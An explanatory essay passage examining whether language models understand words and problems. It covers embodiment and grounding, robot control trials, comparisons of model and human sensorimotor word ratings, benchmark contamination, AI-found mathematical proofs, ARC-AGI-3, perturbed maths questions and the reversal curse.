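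The models may have failed at the dishwasher even though they can recognise a dish, just as a driver with numb fingers may know what a wheel nut is but be unable to thread it. Success at the abacus is also weak evidence of skill with objects, since a model can work out the sum without a body and then only has to move some beads. The trial also took place in a simulator, which includes wear, slack and slipping only if somebody has programmed them in.

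A model's performance also depends heavily on how it connects to the robot. Anthropic reported in 2026 that models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller that developers had already trained to move the robot. The controller then supplies much of the physical skill, and the language model decides how to use it.

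The robotics company XDOF tested GPT-6.2 Astra on a real two-armed robot, running 16 tasks 30 times each. It succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) from the Chinese technology news site 量子位. It tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which models had failed to do in all 143 previous trials. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks general language models first and second as robot controllers, ahead of every system built specifically for robots, though most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

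Google DeepMind builds a vision-language-action model for robots, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, introduced the latest version. The company tested it on more than 200 real tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists some of the results. Success at closing a toolbox lid rose from 0% with the earlier model to 93%, and at brushing rubbish into a dustpan from 0% to 52%.

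A humanoid robot running Google DeepMind's models also worked on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. It picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them, with a 96% success rate. One model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026) points out that Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts this figure covers or how fast the robot worked.

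All these robots correctly handle some of the objects their words name, which a system can't do without a real or simulated body. They are still far from T3. A robot that sorts brackets can't necessarily discuss them, and none of these trials tested whether what a robot says about an object is consistent with how it handles it.

Harnad also cares how a learner acquires a category. Robots often learn by imitation. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* (2026), the test's designer explains that a person steers a robot through a task hundreds of times and developers then train a model on the recordings. He was surprised that the company Physical Intelligence had taught robots to insert keys and spread peanut butter by sight alone, with no sense of force.

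The practice runs at Artificial Analysis were closer to trial and error, but only files carried over from one run to the next. A model might note that a bead sticks unless the finger pushes from below. In the next run it has to read the note, whereas a child who had learned the same thing would push from below without one. On Harnad's view, the words in the note mean nothing to the model. His argument doesn't rule out a robot learning 1,000 categories by acting on them, so the shortfall comes from how developers train current systems, not from a permanent limit on machines.

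### What models know about the bodily side of words

Loading laundry depends on things that people seldom write down, such as how a wet sheet slides back over the rim of the drum. If text describes movement badly, models trained on it should also capture less of the role movement plays in ordinary concepts. Researchers can test this by comparing models' concepts with people's. The comparison is useful because, as *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) argues, if grounded and ungrounded learners form concepts with no measurable differences, there is little basis for claiming that grounding matters to those concepts.

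Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed comparison, in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They used existing human ratings of about 4,400 English words on 18 dimensions. Seven dimensions, rated by 829 people, were not directly about the senses or movement, such as how pleasant a thing is or how easy it is to imagine. Of the other 11, rated by 3,500 people, six concerned sensing, including touch, taste and awareness of the inside of the body, and five concerned action with parts of the body, such as the legs or the mouth.

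GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM were trained on text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were also trained on images. Each model rated the words four times, following nearly the same instructions as the human raters. When Xu and colleagues asked the models how much they experienced a word through their senses or movements, the models answered that they had no bodies, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience it. The study therefore measures functional understanding of human bodies, not what the models feel.

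To compare the ratings, Xu and colleagues used a rank correlation. When there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of words and d is the difference between a word's two ranks. Suppose people rank five words by how much they involve the hands, in the order "spanner", "rope", "door", "road", "justice". A model that swaps the first two and the last two has four differences of 1, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical rankings would give 1 and unrelated ones about 0.

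The following correlations with human ratings come from the published study and its earlier version, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*:

| Dimension | Type | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | Non-sensorimotor | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Exciting or calm | Non-sensorimotor | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Concrete or abstract | Non-sensorimotor | 0.71 | 0.93 |
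| Easy to imagine | Non-sensorimotor | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experienced by sight | Sensory | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Experienced through the feet or legs | Motor | 0.38 | 0.58 |

For the seven non-sensorimotor dimensions, the median was 0.64 for GPT-3.5 and 0.77 for GPT-4. For the eleven sensory and motor dimensions, the medians were 0.35 and 0.57.

People also disagree with one another, so Xu and colleagues checked whether each model differed from individual people more than those people differed among themselves. They found no sign that it did in 16 of the 28 non-sensorimotor comparisons (four models on seven dimensions). The same was true of 4 of the 24 sensory comparisons and 2 of the 20 motor ones.

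All six of those sensory and motor matches belonged to GPT-4. They included taste and touch, though GPT-4 can neither taste nor touch. Its ratings for the hands and arms also agreed with people's ratings as closely as people's agreed with each other. The study is therefore weaker evidence that a body is needed than its title suggests. The title describes the models as "without grounding". GPT-4 had learned from images, but images contain no flavours that could explain its match on taste.

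Xu and colleagues credit much of GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 to images. They used human ratings to measure how closely each dimension is related to sight, and GPT-4 had improved most on the dimensions most closely related. The strength of a dimension's relation to sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains across dimensions, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM.

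But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many undisclosed ways besides being trained on images, and the study could not separate their effects. Xu and colleagues also report that a newer model, DeepSeek-V3, performed about as well as GPT-4. They take this to confirm that models still struggle with sensory and motor features. But DeepSeek-V3 learned only from text, so its result also suggests that better training on text can produce much of the improvement they attribute to images.

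One proposed explanation for the poor motor ratings is that people write less about movement. Another is that concepts of movement depend more on having a body. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (2026) describes a later finding that further training on some of the human sensory and motor ratings substantially improved a model's ratings of other words. This favours the first explanation, or something close to it, because a few thousand numbers cannot give a model a body. The model must already have had much of the relevant information, or have needed only to learn how people use the scale.

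Ratings may also be too easy a test, because the researcher names the dimension. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) instead had 21 newer models list properties of abstract concepts in their own words, repeating two experiments that psychologists had run with people. The kinds of property the models listed differed consistently and widely from those people listed, although the paper cites other studies in which models could approximate people's ratings of emotion and of sensory and motor experience. A model may therefore rate a concept's connection to a bodily feeling much as people do, yet not mention the feeling unless asked. The difference could lie in the models' concepts or only in what they have learned to write, and a list of properties cannot show which.

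### What people born blind know about colour

Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born blind or with little sight handled colour concepts much as sighted people do. A person who has never seen red can know that it is closer to orange than to blue, that ripe tomatoes are usually red and that a car is red only because somebody chose the paint. Much of this knowledge must come from what other people say. These findings count against the view that people can't have a rich concept of something perceptible without the sense needed to perceive it.

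Blind people's knowledge of colour does not show that words would be enough for a learner with no senses at all. Somebody born blind has held tomatoes, felt the sun on one side of a parked car and talked with people about things around them both. Harnad's account predicts that such a person can learn colour words indirectly, through words they have grounded directly. Xu and colleagues mention the idea that language could serve as a substitute body for a model, and compare it with the "ungrounded" colour knowledge of blind people. By Harnad's standard, "ungrounded" is the wrong word, because this knowledge rests on a great deal of direct experience through their other senses.

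Bender objects to any comparison of language models to Deafblind people. She traces the comparison to a 2021 essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, then at Google, which drew on Helen Keller's writings, and she found it again in a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026. She argues that Agüera y Arcas cannot show that models are like people, with inner lives and relationships, and that the analogy therefore likens Blind and Deafblind people to something plainly not human because of their disability.

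The objection that comparing models to blind people is demeaning stands whatever models can do. The objection that the comparison is mistaken applies to drawing conclusions about models from blind people, since the two differ in nearly everything that Harnad and Bender think important. It does not apply to the narrower argument that blind people's knowledge shows that people don't need sight to have concepts of colour, because that argument is only about people and treats blind people as experts on what a person can learn without seeing.

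### Does a camera or a body make words refer?

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They are not necessary because, on their account, post-training can give a text-only model states whose function is to carry information about the world. To show that images are not sufficient, *The Vector Grounding Problem* uses CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. Leaving out a scaling factor, training raises the probability

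P(caption j | picture i) = e^(s_ij) / Σₖ e^(s_ik)

for the caption that belongs to the picture, where s_ij measures how similar the two vectors are.

Training rewards CLIP for matching images with their original captions, whether or not the captions are true. If everyone captioned photographs of jacks "wheel nut", CLIP would meet its training objective by matching those photographs with "wheel nut". Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that CLIP connects words with pictures but does not have the function of being right about jacks. They allow that a photograph may give more direct access than a sentence to some properties, such as shape. Captioned pictures can also settle some questions that the structure of text leaves open. For example, a model can learn which side is left from photographs captioned "the jack is to the left of the wheel", without a body.

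They use SayCan, a robot with a language model inside it, to argue that having a body is not enough to give a model's words meaning. When someone asks for an apple, the language model breaks the request into steps, such as finding the apple and picking it up, and other software moves the robot. Nobody trains the language model on whether the apple arrives. Its internal states would be the same if the robot did not exist, so the robot cannot be what makes those states about apples.

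A 2020 experiment by Hill and colleagues does meet their standard. An agent in a simulated room looked at unfamiliar objects and was told their names, such as "dax". It then had to pick up a dax on request, and its training depended on whether it succeeded. Harnad should also find this more persuasive than SayCan, because the agent learned what to do with a dax from its mistakes. However, the experiment involved only a few invented objects on a screen, not 1,000 real categories.

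Tools can provide the same kind of feedback without a camera or a limb. Suppose a text-only model can read a tyre-pressure sensor and switch on a pump. It receives only strings such as "18 psi", but each string comes from a particular tyre at that moment, with no human writer in between. If the model runs the pump and the reading does not rise, it has evidence from the tyre that something is wrong. Harnad could reply that one number is too little for the model to tell tyres from balloons. That is a reason to add more sensors, but the additions need not involve vision or hands.

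The robot trials show that a language model can connect words with perception and action, at least while it controls a robot. Astra found a box through a camera and carried it to the shelf it was told to use. It did this after five practice runs per task, so it probably learned most of what it knew about boxes and shelves in earlier training. The trial may therefore be better evidence of how much a system can learn about acting before it has a body than of what a body adds.

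A robot's success rate cannot settle the objection about reference, and neither can a test score. Two copies of a model might carry a box equally well, even if one had trained for a long time on the results of its own attempts and the other had been connected to the robot that morning. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, that training could have helped give the first copy's word "box" its reference, but connecting the second copy to the robot did not affect whether its word refers to boxes. Switching the robot off would not change what either copy's word refers to.

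## Do high test scores show understanding?

A learner driver who gets 48 out of 50 on a theory test probably understands the rules of the road, though she could have memorised the answers. How much her score shows depends on how likely she would be to get it without understanding the rules. In general,

odds after the score = odds before × P(score | understanding) / P(score | no understanding)

Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance that a model understands car engines, and the model then scores 90% on a test. Suppose also that a system that understands engines would do this well nine times in ten, and one that doesn't would do so three times in ten. The score is then three times as likely from a system that understands, so the sceptic's odds should rise from 1:9 to 3:9, or a probability of only 25%. If a system without understanding would do this well only once in a hundred attempts,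 the score would be 90 times as likely from a system that understands, and the estimate should rise to 91%.

The fraction falls towards 1 if the model was trained on the answers or if the questions contain clues to them. It can also be 1 because the test doesn't measure what the sceptic says the model lacks. For example, exam marks may have no bearing on whether the model consciously experiences meaning.

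### Had the model seen the questions before?

Contamination means that the training data contains test questions or close copies of them. If a model has memorised the answers to 40 questions out of 100 and gets half of the other 60 right, it scores 70%. Only a fresh test would show that it gets 50% of new questions right.

Keller and Eisenmann describe how this problem affected early tests of whether models can keep track of what other people believe. In a typical question, someone puts an object down and leaves, another person moves it, and the model has to say where the first person will look for it. A 2024 study found that GPT-4 did as well as people on these questions and better than people on irony. Critics replied that the questions came from earlier studies and were probably in GPT-4's training data. Another team wrote new tests, on which GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below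 people. In a third study, an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new questions, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Contamination may have inflated the first result, but it can't explain GPT-4's success on the new questions.

According to Live in the Future (2026), an OpenAI vice-president announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of Erdős's problems, pointed out that the model had only found solutions that people had already published. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, a problem with no published solution. Bloom signed the companion paper. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggested in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough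 yet* that people had made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can also do well on questions it has never seen if they contain a cue that happens to correlate with the right answer. Two 2019 studies of BERT, a now outdated model, made this problem famous.

Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao found that BERT had relied on words such as "not" in a test where a model reads a short argument and picks the unstated assumption that makes it work. For example, the argument might be "The spare wheel is under the boot floor, so you should empty the boot first," and the choices "The floor does not lift with luggage on it" and "The floor lifts with luggage on it." BERT's best score was 77%, three points below the average for people with no training in the task. But when Niven and Kao showed BERT only the two choices, it still reached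 71%.

They then added a second version of each question, with the opposite conclusion and the other answer correct. If the argument now concludes that you need not empty the boot, the right assumption is that the floor lifts with luggage on it. In the new test, "not" appeared equally often in right and wrong choices, and BERT's best score fell to 53%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen tested whether BERT could tell when one sentence follows from another. "The driver paid the mechanic" does not follow from "The driver was paid by the mechanic", although the two sentences share all their content words. BERT had scored 84% on a standard test of this skill. The researchers then gave it sentence pairs designed to expose a reliance on shared words. When the second sentence did not follow from the first, BERT usually said that it did, and so performed far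 worse than guessing. Adding similar pairs to its training data largely fixed the problem.

In both studies, BERT had trained on thousands of examples written in the same way as the test questions, so it had plenty of opportunity to learn their quirks. Current models usually take a test without such training, so they have less opportunity to do this. If the answer must be a number or a proof, there are no answer choices to contain cues.

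### Fifty unpublished calculations

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 theoretical physics problems from experts around the world. To their knowledge, nobody had published the answers. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and the answers are numbers that are hard to guess.

One problem concerns the Page time, a quantity from the theory of black holes. A published paper calculates it for a model with five dimensions, and the problem is to calculate it for one with four. This requires finding the paper, reworking its equations and writing a program to solve them, which took one of the paper's authors about a day.

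Chandra and colleagues gave each problem to five agents, which are models with tools for tasks such as writing and running programs. Each agent tried each problem once with web search and once without.

| Model | Correct with web search | Correct without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
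| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

The results without web search suggest that the models have memorised much of the physics literature, since many problems need formulas that the questions don't supply. But a student who knows the formulas by heart still has to adapt them to a new problem, and the weaker models often failed to do this. On the Page time problem, Gemini and GLM used formulas from the paper that are valid only in five dimensions, a mistake one would expect from a system that recombines what it has read. Even Opus once used starting values from a paper it had found online instead of those in the question, though it got the same problem right without web search.

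Contamination is unlikely to explain Astra's score, though Chandra and colleagues can't rule it out, because some of the experts had used AI tools to help solve their problems. Astra's answers differed from the experts' on several problems, and when the experts checked, they found that they had made mistakes and Astra was right. A model repeating leaked answers would have repeated those mistakes.

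The larger gap is between doing calculations and doing physics. Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist has to build a theory, choose a question and turn it into a calculation before anyone can work out an answer. In their experience, agents are poor at swapping a problem that is too hard for a simpler one that is just as interesting, and when asked to invent problems, they tend to dwell on details that people find dull. These are impressions rather than measurements, but they concern abilities that ready-made problems cannot test.

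### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out what problem it has to solve. It consists of simple computer games with no instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what each action does, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report by the test's organisers, describes the aim of the ARC tests as "easy for humans, hard for AI".

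*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes an early version of the benchmark with six games, three of them private. Each game had eight to ten levels, and each new level introduced new rules, so a player who had only memorised one level's moves would get stuck on the next. Agents scored by completing levels, and the number of actions only broke ties. Agents could therefore use blind trial and error, because the time limit allowed up to 96,000 actions per game.

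The full version compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people take, so a system that finishes a game by trying nearly everything scores badly. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve all the games and the leading models scored below 1%. In November, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, verified that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

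A setup is the software that connects a model to the game, and it can determine how the game appears to the model and how much the model can remember of its earlier moves. If the adapted setup only let Astra keep its notes, the standard score underestimates what Astra can work out, just as an exam in faint print underestimates a student. If the setup also suggested ways to explore, some of the credit for the 100% belongs to the people who wrote it. The 70.3% is fairer for comparing models. Both scores are far above 1%, so the choice of setup can't explain most of the improvement.

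A more serious concern is that developers may have trained their models on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the launch report, warns that earlier versions of the test became vulnerable once training data began to target them. Keeping some games private prevents a model from memorising them, but a developer could still invent thousands of others in the same style and train a model on them. A model trained this way would have learned something real about exploring unfamiliar games, but its score would be weaker evidence of how it copes with other kinds of unfamiliar situation.

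### A theorem that nobody had written down

A proof of an open conjecture is harder to explain away, because no practice version exists. The most famous example of 2026 came in September, when Quanta Magazine reported that 10,000 OpenAI agents had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had tackled the problem after learning of a method that he and a colleague were using on a related one. OpenAI denied this, according to Scientific American. The proof is correct either way, but the dispute makes it harder to say how much of the idea came from the agents.

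The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October is a better case to examine. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) describes as a set of switches and a list of rules. Each rule gives a position for three switches, and at least one of the three must be in its given position. Suppose one rule is "A on, B on or C on" and another is "A off, B off or C on". Turning C on satisfies both. The aim is to find out whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule on the list. Ten switches have about 1,000 settings, and a few hundred have more settings than the observable universe has atoms.

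Researchers had found methods that were quicker than trying every setting, but the time still grew exponentially with the number of switches. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that it always would. Their hypothesis says that there is some number c above zero such that every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for the hardest puzzles with n switches. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's method in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog he shares with Bill Gasarch:

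(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n × log log n / √(log n))

Here m is the number of rules, and O means "up to a constant factor". To compare this with 2ᶜⁿ, we can divide the second exponent by n, which gives log log n / √(log n), ignoring the constant. With logarithms to base 2, this ratio is 0.66 when log n is 100, 0.13 when log n is 10,000 and 0.02 when log n is a million. It eventually falls below any positive c, so the hypothesis is false.

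The fall is extremely slow. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the version of the method that achieves this bound tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and rules, far more than any computer could store. The discovery is therefore useless for solving real puzzles, but it removes the support for many results that assumed the hypothesis.

OpenAI also released a version of the proof for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so a plausible argument with a gap would fail. The main remaining risk, as Gasarch points out in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), is that somebody may translate the theorem into Lean incorrectly, so that Lean checks a different theorem. Szeider looked for this mistake and found that the Lean version correctly states the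 intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

Memorised answers can't account for the proof, because no proof was known. The literature favoured the opposite conclusion. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow wrote that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove complexity assumptions soon, and researchers kept building on them. A system that repeated what computer scientists usually write would have assumed that the hypothesis was true.

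Blind luck can't explain it either. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a separate refutation and reports that a Claude model wrote 14 million tokens and found the core of it without human input. That is roughly ten million words, which is very few for a random search because the number of possible texts grows so fast with their length. The model must have had some way of telling promising ideas from hopeless ones.

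A sceptic can still say that the models combined techniques that people had invented. Sébastien Bubeck said much the same about the earlier disproof of Erdős's conjecture, in which the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Gasarch suggests, sarcastically, that most mathematicians also combine known ideas and write up their proofs badly. If combining known techniques to settle a question that experts had left open for 27 years doesn't require understanding, then much published mathematics doesn't either.

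The quality of the writing is a better reason for doubt, since a person who understands a proof can usually explain it. Impagliazzo told 许 that the first version OpenAI sent was completely unreadable, and a team of experts prepared a clearer one before the release. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". But a model that writes an unreadable proof may still be able to write a readable one. Gasarch reports that Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of another AI proof and got one.

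### Does mathematics need contact with the world?

The hypothesis is about strings of symbols, a proof is also a string of symbols, and Lean is a program that checks such proofs. A sceptic may therefore accept that a model understands 3-SAT but deny that this has any bearing on whether it understands physical things such as wheel nuts. The refutation is similar to Bender and Koller's test of running Java code, which a model could pass without connecting any word to a physical thing. Even the physics problems involve no contact with matter, because Chandra and colleagues checked the answers against other calculations, not experiments.

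The reply successfully defends the objection about reference, but a sceptic who says that mathematics needs no contact with the physical world can no longer use the lack of contact to deny that models understand mathematics. The sceptic could instead say that people's mathematical ideas grow out of counting and handling things, and that a model without this experience only imitates those ideas. This is a claim about how people learn, and it would now be false if it also implied that a system without such experience would fail at advanced mathematics.

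In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow writes that settling P versus NP needs new techniques that AI won't find on its own. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. He also admits that in 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, and didn't imagine it would soon find the proofs itself.

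### Is behaviour enough?

We judge other people's intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. Chen, Belkin and colleagues apply the same standard to machines in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2 February 2026). They conclude that "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

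They set out three levels of evidence rather than relying on any single test, according to Johnson's summary for the University of California. The lowest level covers basic literacy and ordinary conversation. The next covers expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They argue that the leading models had already reached the first two levels, and that the highest can't be a condition for human-level intelligence because few people reach it.

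The case for the highest level has grown stronger since February, at least in mathematics. By December the list of AI proofs included the Riemann hypothesis, and Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) names P versus NP as the biggest open problem left. But Chandra and colleagues wrote in October that autonomous agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in physics.

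*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply published four days after Chen and colleagues' argument appeared in *Nature*, objects that they switch from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. The difference matters because many people use "AGI" for something more demanding, such as a system that can do nearly any job a person can. A model could handle many kinds of problem without meeting that definition. Its larger objection is that the question is a bad one.

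Another problem with the comparison with people is that, as Mitchell and Krakauer warn, a fair test of a person may not be a fair test of a machine. A motorist who can explain why to loosen the wheel nuts first can probably also tell when the jack is about to slip, because people who have learned one have usually learned the other. We know much less about which abilities go together in language models, which can do a day's work in physics and then use a formula for the wrong number of dimensions. Chen and colleagues are right to ask for a wide range of evidence, since it can partly make up for this gap in our knowledge. But what they call intelligence is close to functional understanding, so their conclusion doesn't settle whether models understand in the other senses.

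### A machine that looks up every answer

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine meant to show that sensible behaviour is never enough to make something intelligent. In his thought experiment, programmers write down every sensible typed conversation that could take place in an hour. A judge types a sentence, and the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with all three lines and prints the fourth. It can continue this way for the full hour, whatever the judge types. Block held that the machine has the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence in its answers belongs to the programmers.

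Block argued against the view that being intelligent simply means being able to give sensible replies. The machine can give them but isn't intelligent, so the definition is wrong. He concluded that intelligence also depends on how a system produces its answers. Nobody could build the machine, but that doesn't affect the argument, because a definition has to cover possible cases as well as actual ones.

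A real model is too small to store the table that Block's machine uses. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters can store 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Even if the judge had only two sensible choices for each token and each table entry took a single bit, the table would be too big for the model to store by the judge's 44th token, about two sentences into the conversation. So a model that can answer whatever the judge types must work out most of its replies. The exception is a contaminated test, because a model can easily store a few hundred memorised answers, and on those questions it resembles Block's machine.

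Being small doesn't show that a system understands, though. A pocket calculator can add any two ten-digit numbers with a short procedure, whereas a table of those sums would need about 10²⁰ entries. Few people would say that the calculator understands numbers, and it can't answer any question that isn't a sum. A model that can refute a hypothesis about switches, calculate a Page time and work out the rules of an unfamiliar game needs many procedures and a way of choosing among them. For anyone who defines understanding by ability, explaining how the model does this would explain most of its understanding. Keller and Eisenmann contrast such definitions with "model-based" ones, which also require the right internal representations. A test score is only indirect evidence of those representations.

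### What the scores settle

The results of 2026 show that language models can answer questions whose answers are not in their training text. They also show that cues in the questions don't explain all of the models' success, because an open problem has no answer key for a cue to match. By the definition of functional understanding used here, the best models understand some parts of mathematics and theoretical physics, since they draw inferences and handle new cases there.

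The scores don't show how far that understanding extends. Each one covers a particular kind of problem. A person who could solve those problems would rarely fail at much easier ones, but finding out whether the same is true of models requires a different kind of test. Even a perfect record wouldn't show whether a model's words refer to physical things, whether anyone can hold it to what it says or whether it experiences anything.

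## What do failures on altered or easy problems show?

A perturbation test changes details of a problem and checks whether the answer changes only when it should. For example, the steps for changing a car's wheel don't depend on the car's colour, but they are slightly different if the car is on a garage lift, because the ground no longer keeps the wheel from turning with the spanner. Someone who understands the job would adjust their answer for the lift but not for the colour.

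Sceptics get their strongest experimental evidence from models' failures on altered or easy problems. They argue that a system that understood a problem could also solve a reworded version, or one with an irrelevant fact added. If a model can't, they conclude that it must have solved the original without understanding it.

### New numbers and small kiwis

GSM8K is a popular set of school maths questions that need only the four basic operations. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of the questions into templates and filled in each one 50 times with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models tested did worse on the new versions. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, fell from 87% to 79%. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell from 96% to 92.7%, while GPT-4o hardly changed. The paper suggests that current models can't reason logically and instead try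 to reproduce steps from their training data.

These drops are weak evidence. With 100 original questions, chance alone typically moves a score by about √(p(1 − p)/100), where p is the share of such questions the model can answer. For p = 0.96 this is two percentage points, so o1-preview's drop of 3.3 points could easily be due to chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results would not be statistically significant under assumptions that some critics prefer. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) re-tested 20 of the models and found a significant change in only eight. The new versions of the questions also contained larger numbers. Allowing for this removed the effect in four of the eight, which suggests that those four had trouble with arithmetic rather than with working out what to calculate.

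The drop is much harder to dismiss when the new version includes an irrelevant fact. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Adding irrelevant facts like this lowered GPT-4o's score from 94.9% to 63.1% and o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%.

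Some of the questions are unfair. One asks how much more ten loaves at $9 cost than ten muffins at $3, "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated food and answered $39. Many people might do the same, because someone who adds a condition to a question usually thinks it matters. This doesn't excuse mistakes on the kiwi question, because small kiwis still count towards the total.

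Mirzadeh and colleagues never released these questions, so Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, created a new set. They also added harmless clauses of about the same length, to find out what it was about the irrelevant facts that misled the models. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from late 2024, scored as follows:

| What the researchers added | Correct answers |
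|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.0% |
| A harmless clause without a number | 94.1% |
| A harmless clause with a number | 89.8% |
| A tempting clause with the same number | 78.0% |

Adding extra text lowered the model's accuracy by about one percentage point. Including a number in that text lowered it by another four points, and making the text look like part of the calculation lowered it by another twelve. Most of the drop therefore came from text that seemed relevant to the calculation, rather than from changes to the wording in general.

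The size of the drop also depends on the details of the test. Gemma 2 9B lost 57 points in the original study but 30 in the rebuilt one, which used different clauses and gave the model no worked examples beforehand.

In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 newer models, including GPT-5, by changing the story in a question but keeping its numbers and answer. A question about a spreading plague might become one about a spreading rumour. GPT-5 scored 1.3 points lower than on the original questions when only the names and numbers changed, and 7.6 points lower when the story changed as well.

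Part of that larger drop comes from how Singh and colleagues chose the questions. They discarded many of the new versions that three other models all solved. Suppose a model solves 95 of 100 reworded questions, including 60 easy ones that researchers then discard. Its score falls to 35 out of 40, or 87.5%, though its answers haven't changed. Some rewording also made a question harder. For example, a shopper with $1,100 has $11 left in one version and 1% left in another, which adds a calculation.

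Singh and colleagues also report that models sometimes gave the original answer to faulty versions in which changed numbers had made that answer wrong. This supports the sceptics more directly, because it is hard to explain except by memory of the original question. The effect of rewording also suggests memorisation. It lowered scores by about 5% on a reasoning test from 2022 but not at all on one from November 2025, which models had had little chance to memorise.

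### Learning a fact in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when asked for it by description, but the right description 0.1% of the time when given the name. When it had learned facts with the name first, it was no more likely to answer a description with the right name than with a random name. Using larger models, adding paraphrases and including examples of other facts in both orders did not help.

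"The Reversal Curse" also reports a similar gap with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question. This is weaker evidence, because web pages mention a celebrity such as Tom Cruise far more often than his mother, and people would also find the reverse question harder.

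The failure disappears when the fact is in the prompt. If a user tells GPT-4 that A is B, it can work out that B is A. So the model can make the inference, but training did not store the fact in a way that let the model retrieve it in reverse. People have a milder form of the problem. Most can't say the alphabet backwards nearly as fast as forwards, and a learner of German may recognise the word for "spanner" but be unable to produce it. Still, someone who has learned who composed a piece can usually say what that person composed.

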